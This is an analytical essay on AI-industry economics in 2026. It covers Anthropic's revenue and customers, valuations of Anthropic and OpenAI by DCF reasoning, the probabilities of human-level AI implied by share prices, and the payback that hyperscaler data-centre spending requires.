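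Anthropic's second-quarter profit of $974 million was well above the $559 million that The Next Web had reported as the projection. Its third-quarter loss of $567 million includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable, but it is safer to call it close to break-even after paying for research.

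### Few customers, free to leave

Anthropic's five largest customers provide a quarter of its revenue, according to Damodaran. About 250 customers paid at least $10 million each over the year to September, and more than 11,900 paid at least $100,000. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers it already had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, so most of its growth has come from existing customers.

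These customers have committed to little future spending. About 80% of first-half revenue came from usage charges, and many contracts let the customer cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that, as of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter alone. The company is offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, while its own commitments to buy computing run for many years.

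According to a widely repeated figure, 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The figure comes from the monthly AI Index published by Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist. He sometimes describes it as a share of the two developers' revenue, but his data include only payments made through Ramp, so they exclude consumers and companies that do not use Ramp. The top 1% of Ramp's customers is about 850 firms.

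In September the typical firm in this group spent $9,568 per employee on AI, 3.1% less than in July, and SaaStr concluded that the heaviest spenders had stalled. But in October Kharazian put the figure at about $10,200, a new high. Ramp warns that the group is small enough for a few firms to move the number.

The concentration of spending in a few firms is a more lasting worry than the dip. The top 1% are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so one bad year for start-ups could make many of them cut back at once. The median firm on Ramp spent about $16 per employee in October. SaaStr calculates that it would take about 600 median firms to replace one heavy spender of the same size.

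Demand is narrow, according to Ramp's new figures by department. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, though they spent less than at their summer peak. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%.

SaaStr attributes most of the leading developers' revenue to a few hundred companies with agents running day and night. But Stevens and Kharazian report in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (2026) that businesses' token use follows the working week and falls sharply at weekends, much like their card spending. This doesn't rule out automation, since an agent that answers customers may also have less to do on a Sunday. It does suggest that people still start and supervise most of the work, so today's revenue does not depend on AI that can work unsupervised.

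### Falling prices

The average price that Ramp's customers paid for a million tokens fell by 21% in the month to early November. After such a fall, customers must buy about 27% more tokens (1/0.79 times as many) to keep a developer's revenue steady. They bought roughly that many more, since total AI spending rose by 1.65% in October. Usage is growing very fast, but price cuts are cancelling out nearly all of the effect on revenue.

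In *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026), Kharazian expects cheaper models to threaten OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth. High margins attract competitors. In the earlier example, a rival with the same costs could charge $5 instead of $10 and still keep 70% of the price. Open models add to the pressure on prices because many companies can sell access to the same model without having to recover the cost of training it. Anthropic has been cutting prices too. A task costs customers about 40% less on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Claude Opus 5.

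The leaders still have some protection from price competition. The most advanced models took 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than in September. When an engineer's hour costs far more than the tokens she uses, a model that saves her ten minutes of corrections is worth a higher price. This argument is weaker for customer support, where many questions are simple enough that a cheap model may answer them adequately. Kharazian therefore expects the spread of AI beyond engineering to favour fast, inexpensive models. He also expects SpaceX's AI business to push prices down. Its share of Ramp's customers rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3%.

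### What customers get for their money

Estimates of how many businesses use AI differ by a factor of two. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September. The data come from Ramp, so "all businesses" means Ramp's customers. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American businesses, and *Fortune* reported in December that about a quarter of them use AI. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. The Census figure is the better guide to the whole economy, but it counts a firm that uses a free chatbot the same as one that spends millions on AI.

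How useful AI must be to justify its price varies by customer. If an employee costs $10,000 a month and works 160 hours, AI at $16 a month pays for itself by saving her 15 minutes a month. At $10,200 a month, it must be worth as much as a second employee.

The evidence on time saved supports paying for the cheap subscription much better than the expensive one. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Workers reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time on average, worth about $300 a month for the employee above. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or hours in the records. Also in 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant at different times. The assistant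 raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%, and novices gained the most.

Studies of programming, where customers spend most, have produced less consistent results. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. Many had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the true benefit was probably larger. The models have improved a great deal since both tests, but the first result is still a reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

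Surveys of managers have this weakness too. In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. Managers can rarely isolate that effect in the accounts, so a "no" may mean that AI had no effect or that nobody could measure it. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for a paper published in early 2026. More than 80% reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years, though about 70% of the firms used it.

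The most famous figure of this kind, now mainly of historical interest, comes from a group at MIT, which reported in the summer of 2025 that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The group had reviewed about 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and questioned 153 senior leaders at conferences, which is not a representative sample. The 95% also covered only AI tools built for a particular business. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had tried one and 5% had put one into full use with measurable benefits. By that count, a quarter of the organisations that tried one succeeded, and most of the 95% had never tried one. By comparison, about 40% of organisations had put general chatbots into use.

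### Why use spreads slowly

In November 2026 the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of AI's effects on society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving rapidly, but they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

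Ramp's data fit this well. Engineering dominates spending, and programmers can test what a model writes and already work in ways that make its output easy to use. A hospital or an insurer first has to decide who checks the model's work, who is responsible for its errors and which jobs to reorganise. Anthropic's revenue fits less well, since it was about twelve times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Organisations can evidently change quickly when the benefit is large and easy to verify. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right about other organisations, ordinary adoption may produce a great deal of revenue but take decades to do so, which would suit patient shareholders better than lenders.

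### Wider use or better models

The weak reading requires wider paid use, and there is plenty of room for it. Three-quarters of American businesses report no use of AI, and the typical firm on Ramp spends less per employee than the price of a lunch. Anthropic's accounts also show that a developer can earn a high margin on AI that still needs supervision, which disproves the critics' crude claim that language models lose money on every sale.

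But revenue has grown mostly because a few customers bought much more, not because use spread widely. The models also improved throughout, so these sales don't show how much customers would pay for the same models if progress stopped. The growth in 2026 therefore supports the middle reading at least as much as the weak one. Customer support comes closest to a separate test of the weak reading, because it is routine work outside engineering that cheaper models can often do. Its share of Ramp's classified spending rose to 13.3% in four months, which is encouraging, but Kharazian doubts that support alone can bring OpenAI and Anthropic outsized gains.

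## What the share prices of AI developers assume

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $68 billion. By early December its shares were worth about $2.2 trillion, or 32 times that revenue. Buyers at that price are paying mainly for profits they hope to see in the 2030s, and a rough calculation can show how large those profits must be to justify the price. Whether anything short of human-level AI could produce them depends a good deal on what the buyer paid.

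### From future cash to a price

Analysts can value a company much as investors price the bonds discussed earlier, by working out what each future payment is worth today. This method, called discounted cash flow (DCF), adds up all the cash a company will ever produce for its investors, with later cash counting for less:

V = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + ... + CF_T/(1 + r)^T + TV/(1 + r)^T

V is the company's value today. CF is the cash left over each year after costs, taxes and investment, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors demand. Analysts can't forecast every future year, so they stop at some year T and assume that cash grows at a steady rate g from then on. The value of all cash after year T, called the terminal value, is then TV = CF_T × (1 + g)/(r − g).

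The discount rate has to exceed what safe assets pay. Ten-year American government bonds yielded 5.02% on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Analysts add several percentage points to that yield for risk.

If a small company will produce $5 million in cash next year, $10 million the year after and 3% more each year from then on, it is worth about $134 million today at a discount rate of 10%. The first year accounts for $4.5 million of that, the second for $8.3 million and all later years for $121.6 million. About 90% of the value lies more than two years away, which is normal for a young company.

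Reverse valuation does the same calculation in reverse, starting from the share price and working out how much cash the company must produce. Suppose all the shares of this company cost $200 million and the first year's $5 million is certain. For a buyer to earn 10% a year, cash in the second year must be about $15 million instead of $10 million. If the company turns 30% of its revenue into cash, it needs $50 million in sales that year. If sales fall short, the buyer will earn less than 10% a year, even if she never did this calculation.

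For an AI developer that pays out nothing for a decade, the sum gets simpler. Shareholders who want 10% a year need a $2 trillion company to be worth $2 trillion × 1.1^10, or $5.2 trillion, in ten years. A company whose cash grows by 3% a year for ever is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or about 14 times its yearly cash. It must therefore produce about $363 billion a year by then, and if it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales, its revenue must be $1.2 trillion. In general,

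R = P × (1 + r)^T × (r − g)/m

where R is the revenue the company needs in year T, P is today's price and m is the share of revenue it keeps as profit after tax.

Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, published this kind of calculation in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (August 2026). Assuming a 30% margin and a 10% cost of capital, he calculated that for Anthropic to be worth $2 trillion, it would need revenue of about $1.2 trillion if the AI market matures in ten years and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. The extra five years raise the required revenue by about 60%. The formula reproduces both of his figures if g is 3%.

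### What Anthropic and OpenAI cost

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares, including 147 million that the banks handling the sale had an option to buy. The offering and a private sale of shares together raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

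The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which made the company worth roughly $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The price then fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November before recovering to a record close of $121.04 on 3 December (快科技, *Anthropic上演大反转*, 2026).

News reports give very different values for Anthropic at similar share prices. *Anthropic's $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026) put its value on the first day at $1.3 trillion. On 3 December, *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (每日经济新闻, 2026) gave $1.57 trillion at $118.86 a share, while *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (ABC Bourse, 2026) gave nearly $2.2 trillion at $121.50. The two lower values imply about 13 billion shares. The highest implies about 18 billion because it includes shares that people have a right to receive later.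 The higher count is better for comparing the company's value with its future profits, since those people will own part of the profits too. On that count, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, $1.33 trillion at its low and $2.18 trillion on 3 December. Roughly a tenth of the last figure is cash, including the $114 billion that the company had before the flotation, by Damodaran's reading of the prospectus.

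These swings are a poor guide to what investors think about human-level AI. The shares sold in the flotation are only about 6% of the total, so fairly small trades can move the value of the whole company by hundreds of billions of dollars. ABC Bourse reports that JPMorgan expects index funds to buy $12.7 billion of shares if Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100, which could happen on 11 December. Those purchases would equal about 9% of the shares sold in the flotation.

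OpenAI has no public share price yet, but it plans to list in 2027 (Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Its latest valuation, from a private funding round, is $1.25 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion it first wanted (Ehsan (2026), *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). OpenAI had hoped to raise about $30 billion but cut the target to $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina (2026), *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). It had secured about $11 billion by early November. The round was still open then, and a person familiar with it said the terms might change (*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026)).

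Xinhua reports that OpenAI's run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, investors were paying $25 for each dollar of that revenue, compared with about $32 for Anthropic. Under the assumptions Damodaran used for Anthropic, OpenAI would need revenue of about $760 billion in ten years to justify that valuation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the week of Anthropic's flotation that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. OpenAI's funding round suggests that this was true only at a lower price than he had asked for.

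### What the analysts had to assume

In *Anthropic*, a June research note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) calculated how much cash the company would have to generate to justify the $965 billion at which investors had just valued it. Using a discount rate of 12% and growth of 3% a year after 2030, he found that it would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. He assumed that free cash flow would be 30% to 35% of revenue, which implies revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion. To reach that from $50 billion, revenue would have to grow by 62% to 73% a year for four years, which he says no software company has done at this size.

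The required revenue growth is so fast partly because Rolfes assumes that Anthropic's rapid growth ends in 2030, a convention he calls conservative. With ten years to grow and a 10% discount rate, by the formula above, justifying the same $965 billion takes about $580 billion of revenue in 2036, or growth of 28% a year. Rolfes's central estimate of the company's value was $550 billion to $875 billion. Even the top of his most optimistic range, $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion, is well below the price on 3 December.

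Damodaran published his valuation of Anthropic two days after the company filed its prospectus. He valued it at $1.48 trillion, according to 智通财经's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), assuming revenue near $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5% and a cost of capital of 9.74%. Revenue in 2036 is $200 billion in his worst case and $1.5 trillion in his best. He also assumed that each dollar Anthropic invests will add three dollars of yearly sales, so growing from $50 billion to $1 trillion would take a little over $300 billion of investment. That is a small amount for a business that needs so many computers, but Anthropic rents most of them, so their cost reduces its profit margin instead.

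The lowest valuation of Anthropic in circulation is $144 billion, from the research firm New Constructs. *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) describes this as the worst of the firm's scenarios, in which Anthropic's sales grow by 20% a year from 2028 and its after-tax profit reaches $89 billion in 2035, about what Meta made in the past twelve months. By the formula above, such a profit would be worth more than $500 billion today, so New Constructs presumably expects the growth to require a lot of capital. A middle scenario, with growth of 36% a year, gives a valuation of $1.1 trillion.

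New Constructs also calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $3.6 trillion in 2035 to justify a $2 trillion valuation. That is about 1.4 times the current combined revenue of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle. Damodaran's figure for the same valuation is $1.2 trillion, because he assumes that Anthropic keeps 30% of its revenue as after-tax profit, while New Constructs assumes 10%. Both estimates therefore require nearly the same annual profit, $358 billion for New Constructs and $360 billion for Damodaran, which is about twice what Nvidia earns now.

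The growth rates in the table start from 2026 revenue of $50 billion, which Anthropic will reach if its fourth-quarter revenue matches that of its third quarter.

| Case | Value of Anthropic | Revenue it needs | Kept from each dollar of revenue | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rolfes, pessimistic | $180 billion to $290 billion | $150 billion to $200 billion in 2030 | 15 to 20 cents of free cash | 32% to 41% |
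| Rolfes, June price | $965 billion | $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 | 30 to 35 cents of free cash | 62% to 73% |
| Damodaran, October | $1.48 trillion | about $1 trillion in 2036 | 27.5 cents before tax | 35% |
| Damodaran, August | $2 trillion | about $1.2 trillion in 2036 | 30 cents after tax | 37% |
| New Constructs, worst case | $144 billion | about $445 billion in 2035 | 20 cents after tax | 27% |
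| New Constructs, hoped-for price | $2 trillion | $3.6 trillion in 2035 | 10 cents after tax | 61% |

### A very large market or human-level AI

None of these calculations contains a term for human-level AI, so judging whether the revenue requires it takes a separate estimate. The employee in the earlier example costs $10,000 a month. If AI raises her output by 15%, as it did for the customer-support agents in the 2025 study, and her employer pays the developer a third of that gain, the developer receives $500 a month, or $6,000 a year. To reach $1 trillion in annual revenue, the developer would need 167 million such employees, about as many people as work in the United States.

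That would be an extraordinary market for one company, especially as many jobs are physical and most of the world's workers cost far less than $10,000 a month. But reaching it would only require AI that helps most office workers in rich countries as much as it helped those agents, not human-level AI. By the same calculation, the revenue in Rolfes's calculation requires 58 to 75 million employees.

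AI only as useful as the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 would not be enough. Danish workers reported that those chatbots saved them about 3% of their time. If the developer received a third of the value of that time, it would earn $100 a month from each well-paid user, and it would need more than 800 million such users to reach $1 trillion a year. Damodaran's path therefore depends on something close to the middle reading, in which models keep getting markedly better, or at least on people learning to get much more out of them.

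A small number of heavy users could also bring in as much revenue as many light users. The Ramp customers that spent the most paid about $10,200 per employee in October. At that monthly rate, spending on about 8 million employees would total $1 trillion a year. But those customers are mostly technology companies, and it is far from certain that 8 million people do work that would justify such spending.

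To bring in revenue of $3.6 trillion at $6,000 per employee, a developer would need 600 million employees using its AI, which is close to everybody who works in the rich countries. One developer seems unlikely to earn that much by assisting people. If its AI replaced workers instead, and the developer earned a third of what each had cost, it would need to replace 90 million. This is the only row in the table that seems to need something like human-level AI, and it does so because New Constructs expects a low profit margin.

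### When every company needs the same customers

The prices of Anthropic and OpenAI might each be reasonable alone but unreasonable together. Damodaran and the economist Bradford Cornell called this problem the "big market delusion" in 2020. A new market looks enormous, many companies enter it, and investors price each one as a likely winner without allowing for its rivals' sales.

Suppose customers will spend $2 trillion a year on AI in ten years, and the shareholders of each of five competing developers expect their company to take 40% of it. Any one group of shareholders could be right, but together they have paid for $4 trillion of sales in a $2 trillion market. Prices aren't necessarily too high just because the developers can't all succeed, however. If shareholders gave each developer a one-in-five chance of taking the whole market, the sales they expected, on average, would add up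 to $2 trillion, even though four of the five would end up with nothing.

In August, Damodaran estimated how much revenue the industry would need to justify its market value. He put the combined value of all companies selling AI products and services at $5 trillion, which he thought was probably conservative, and their average margin at 20%. On those figures, they would need revenue of $5 trillion a year in ten years, or more than $8 trillion if the market takes fifteen years to mature. Anthropic and OpenAI now have combined annualized revenue of about $118 billion, and by December the two alone were worth $3.4 trillion.

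Five trillion dollars is around 4% of what the world now produces in a year. By the measure above, reaching it would require employers to pay $6,000 a year for AI for each of more than 800 million well-paid employees. So although no single developer's price clearly requires human-level AI, the prices together come much closer to requiring it. An investor who buys shares in every developer avoids the risk of picking the wrong one, but still loses if the group as a whole is overpriced.

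Competition raises the revenue that AI developers need, because companies that share a market undercut one another and earn lower margins. If the average margin were 10% instead of 20%, they would need $10 trillion of revenue instead of $5 trillion to make the same profit. But nobody knows how large the market will be. Damodaran says his method cannot determine that, though he uses it to dismiss as "fiction" the $22 trillion market that bankers estimated for SpaceX's AI business.

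### Whether anyone can value so young a company

Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, objected in November 2026 that models of this kind cannot value a company as young as Anthropic. The figures give his objection a good deal of support. To justify a $2 trillion valuation, Anthropic needs revenue of $1.2 trillion in ten years at a 10% discount rate and almost $1.9 trillion at 12%, and no evidence could settle which rate is right. Damodaran's best and worst cases for revenue differ by a factor of more than seven, and Rolfes's highest value is nine times his lowest. Anthropic has had substantial sales for only about two years and has never been through a recession. Damodaran himself notes that companies may cut their spending on AI agents in bad times.

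He accepts much of this. He compared reading the prospectus to using the report card of a kindergartner, perhaps a gifted one, to decide how much to put into the child's college fund. He also wrote in August that anyone who claims to know what is coming is "either ignorant or arrogant". But an investor who refuses to model the future still pays a price for the shares, and she will earn a decent return only if profits reach a certain level.

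In practice, the alternative is to compare companies by their price per dollar of run-rate revenue, which is how Damodaran expected investors to price both Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't avoid the difficulty, because judging whether $32 per dollar is cheap or expensive requires a view of future growth and margins. Phalippou's objection is therefore strong against treating $1.48 trillion as Anthropic's value. It is much weaker against the statement that a $2 trillion price requires about $360 billion of yearly profit, because that statement doesn't predict whether the profit will be earned.

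### From a price to a probability

Some people would like to read the market's odds of human-level AI directly from share prices. The break-even formula used earlier for a building programme gives an answer, with the share price P in place of the cost:

p = (P − V_low)/(V_high − V_low)

V_high is the company's value in today's money if human-level AI arrives, and V_low is its value otherwise. The table uses an illustrative V_high of $5 trillion, which by the formula above means revenue of about $3 trillion in ten years at a 30% margin. It shows p for three values of V_low and three of the prices that Anthropic's shares reached within about two weeks.

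| Assumed worth without human-level AI | Low of 25 November ($1.33 trillion) | First close, 19 November ($1.75 trillion) | Close of 3 December ($2.18 trillion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $144 billion (New Constructs, worst case) | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| $1.1 trillion (New Constructs, middle case) | 6% | 17% | 28% |
| $1.48 trillion (Damodaran) | −4% | 8% | 20% |

At the first close, the probability is 33% for somebody who thinks ordinary business would be worth $144 billion, and 8% for somebody who thinks it would be worth $1.48 trillion. The probabilities differ because the two people disagree about how well Anthropic would do without human-level AI. The probabilities also depend on V_high. If it were $10 trillion, they would be about 16% and 3%, but the first would still be several times the second.

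A probability cannot be negative, so the −4% means at least one input was wrong. On 25 November investors evidently thought ordinary business was worth less than Damodaran did, or demanded a higher return than he assumed. Any of the other figures could contain the same error without it being noticeable.

Neither analyst was trying to estimate value in a world without human-level AI. New Constructs' worst case assumes disappointing margins and growth, which could happen at almost any level of AI capability. Damodaran's $1.48 trillion assumes the path he considers most likely, but some of that path's revenue might come from AI more capable than he had in mind. If so, his figure is too high to serve as V_low, and the true p is higher than the table shows. The formula also treats a dollar as equally valuable in both futures. As with government bonds, a payout is worth less to investors if it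 arrives when everyone is rich, so they would need a higher probability to pay the same price.

As with the building programme, a share purchase depends on human-level AI only if the buyer paid more than V_low. If Damodaran's figure is right for ordinary business, investors who bought Anthropic shares when the company was priced at $965 billion can do very well without human-level AI. Without it, those who bought at the December price of $2.18 trillion would own shares worth about a third less than they paid. The strong reading is therefore true only for the second group, even though both groups hold identical shares.

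### Why human-level AI might not enrich shareholders

V_high has so far been assumed to be large, but competition could make it small. If, ten years from now, a developer sold $5 trillion of human-level AI a year but kept only 5 cents of each dollar, it would be worth about $1.4 trillion today, less than Anthropic's offer price. New Constructs already argues that open models leave companies like Anthropic unable to charge enough. In the report that Dina describes, it concludes that it doesn't "think Anthropic has a viable business". Anthropic's margins so far are evidence against that conclusion, but it earned them while it had a lead over most rivals.

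Human-level AI might shorten such leads. Part of a developer's value now lies in scarce researchers. Damodaran notes that Alphabet lost 5.4% of its market value, more than $100 billion, when Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, left in 2026 to found a start-up. If anyone could rent an AI that did such work as well as Dean does, employing people like him would be less of an advantage. A developer could keep its best model for its own research, but then it would have to make money without selling access to that model.

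Governments may also claim part of the gains. Damodaran expects pressure for rules that reserve some work for people, for employers to keep paying staff they have replaced, and for higher taxes on wealth and perhaps on income from AI. He observes that the AI market is largest in the futures where many people lose well-paid jobs. The political risk to shareholders therefore grows with the success they hope for, and adding a point or two to the discount rate does not capture this well. Suppose taxes would take half of V_high, reducing it to $2.5 trillion. With Damodaran's figure as V_low, the probability of human-level AI implied by the price on 3 December would rise from 20% to 69%.

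A state could go further and decide who may use the technology, or take control of it. Officials already treat some of what AI companies do as a security matter. ABC Bourse reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that certain discoveries by large AI companies seriously threatened the encryption that protects sensitive information. A government that took over a developer might compensate its shareholders, but it would have little reason to pay them what human-level AI is worth.

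Shareholders can't count on Anthropic to put them first either. It is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a social mission against profit, and its founders control a majority of the votes. Damodaran complains that the legal form lets the company do almost anything it likes with investors' money and that the founders' control leaves outside shareholders with no influence. People who share Anthropic's worries about dangerous AI may welcome this, but it lowers what a purely financial buyer should pay, since the founders might hold back a very powerful model just when it could earn the most.

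To include these risks in the probability formula, let q be the chance that shareholders collect V_high if human-level AI arrives, and assume that they otherwise get V_low. The probability of human-level AI needed to justify a share price is then p/q. If q is one half and the share price is $121.04, that probability is 40% using Damodaran's figure for ordinary business and 84% using New Constructs' worst case.

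## What the data-centre spending must earn

Anthropic's shareholders can wait until the 2030s for profits. The owner of a data centre has less time, because the chips lose value every year even if nobody rents them. But the data centre is an easier investment to judge, because its return depends on a few years of revenue rather than on the distant future.

### How much the companies spend

Fitzgerald puts the combined 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion, well above what the four companies had planned in January.

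| | January plan for 2026 | October plan for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175 billion to $185 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Meta | $115 billion to $135 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720 billion to $740 billion |

In July, Microsoft planned to spend $175 billion. It has since cut that by $5 billion because outside companies were late in delivering capacity, so the cut is not a sign of weaker demand.

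Spending will probably rise again in 2027. Amazon told shareholders it would spend "meaningfully more", Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion for the four companies is likely. In June, JPMorgan forecast more than $1.1 trillion for the hyperscalers (Estrada's *What bubble?* (2026)). Goldman Sachs strategists expected $1.2 trillion from the five largest American hyperscalers (Al-Eqtisadiah's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026)). The research firm TrendForce has the highest forecast, more than $1.5 trillion, but it covers nine companies, four of them Chinese (Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

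Not all of this money is for AI. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) counts everything the hyperscalers spend above their 2022 level as AI spending, because the bank's analysts think nearly all of the increase has gone to AI. The four companies spent roughly $150 billion in 2022, so by this rule about $590 billion of the $740 billion, or 80%, is for AI. The rule is crude because ordinary cloud computing has also grown since 2022.

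It is unclear how much of the spending goes to training and how much to inference, partly because the same chips can do both. Judging by Anthropic's accounts, up to 73% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 may have gone to research. Training earns nothing until the model is on sale, and Lee and Greenbaum (2026) argue in *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs study, that the mix of training and inference affects how soon companies recover their money more than how much they must invest.

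### The payback formula

The yearly revenue needed to recover an investment is

R = K × [r/(1 − (1 + r)^−n)]/m

K is the money spent, r is the yearly return investors require, n is the number of years the equipment earns money, and m is the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff. The part in square brackets is the formula for the yearly payment on a loan repaid in equal instalments. At 10% interest over five years, a borrower repays 26.4 cents a year for each dollar borrowed.

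If K is $740 billion and the equipment earns money for five years, the owners need about $195 billion a year after running costs. If they keep 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after those costs, R is about $325 billion a year. R rises to about $496 billion if the equipment earns money for only three years, and falls to about $283 billion if it does so for six.

Buildings last longer than chips, so the R in the example is somewhat too high. Alphabet said that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went to data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. If all four companies split their spending this way, and the buildings last 20 years while the equipment lasts five, R falls from $325 billion to about $262 billion. But this lower figure holds only if the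 buildings can house later chips. Lee and Greenbaum report that some data centres designed less than two years ago may already have too little power and cooling for the next generation.

If customers rent only 70% of a data centre's machines, each rented machine has to bring in 43% more than if all were rented. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, treat payback as one of several tests for a bubble and note that it depends on how fully customers use the equipment and how long it lasts.

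The share m also varies. Meta says that Muse, its personal AI agent, takes a lot of computing to run. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would let it earn a profit once sales are large enough.

R is the amount the data centre's owner must receive, but final customers may have to pay considerably more. Anthropic spent about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. If developers with costs like Anthropic's rented all the computers, they would need sales of about $590 billion a year to pay $325 billion in rent. But Meta has no developer to pay when it uses its own computers to choose advertisements, so $590 billion is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

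### When several years fall due together

Companies buy equipment every year, and each year's purchases must earn their own revenue. Fitzgerald's comparisons imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, and they spent roughly $410 billion in 2025. The table also includes the $1 trillion he expects for 2027. It uses a 10% return, a five-year life and a 60% margin throughout.

| Year of spending | Total spending | Revenue needed each year | Spending above the 2022 level | Revenue needed each year for that part |
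| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $250 billion | $110 billion | $100 billion | $44 billion |
| 2025 | $410 billion | $180 billion | $260 billion | $114 billion |
| 2026 | $740 billion | $325 billion | $590 billion | $259 billion |
| 2027 | $1,000 billion | $440 billion | $850 billion | $374 billion |
| Needed in 2028 | | $1,055 billion | | $791 billion |

In 2028 the owners would be recovering four years of spending at once, and they would need about $790 billion for the AI part alone. If they then kept spending $1 trillion a year, five years of purchases would eventually overlap, and they would need $2.2 trillion a year.

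If chips lasted three years instead of five, only three years' purchases would be in use at once, and the total the companies would have to earn would fall slightly, to about $2.0 trillion. But they would have to earn it from three-fifths as many computers, so each computer would have to bring in about 50% more.

Current revenue is far below these sums. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $118 billion a year, a fifth of the $590 billion that final customers might have to pay for 2026's equipment. Other developers and the hyperscalers' own AI products bring in more. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $31 billion a quarter (Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), though that includes ordinary cloud services.

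Amazon's Andy Jassy said in October that the company's cloud business could reach yearly revenue of $1 trillion in five to ten years. Even if it does, the chips bought in 2026 might have worn out by then. Some investors are even more confident. Estrada reports that JPMorgan found cases where a company's market value rose by $25 million for every $15 million it invested in a megawatt of capacity. By the payback formula, such a rise is justified only if revenue is two-thirds higher than the amount needed for a 10% return on the investment.

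### How long a chip earns money

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its expected life. In an example from Lee and Greenbaum, a $50,000 chip with a five-year life adds $10,000 to costs each year. With a three-year life, it would add about $16,700. If the four companies all followed Alphabet's split, they would spend about $480 billion of their $740 billion on equipment. Depreciation would be $80 billion a year over six years, or $160 billion a year over three. Reported profits would therefore differ by $80 billion a year for the same machines bought at the same price.

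Critics say four to six years is too long because Nvidia now releases a much better generation of chips every year. Cahn made this argument in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* in June 2024. Nvidia had announced that its B100 chip would perform 2.5 times as well as the H100 and cost 25% more. If customers could buy as many B100s as they wanted, they would pay only half as much for an H100. Cahn expected buyers to be disappointed by how little their H100s were worth after three or four years.

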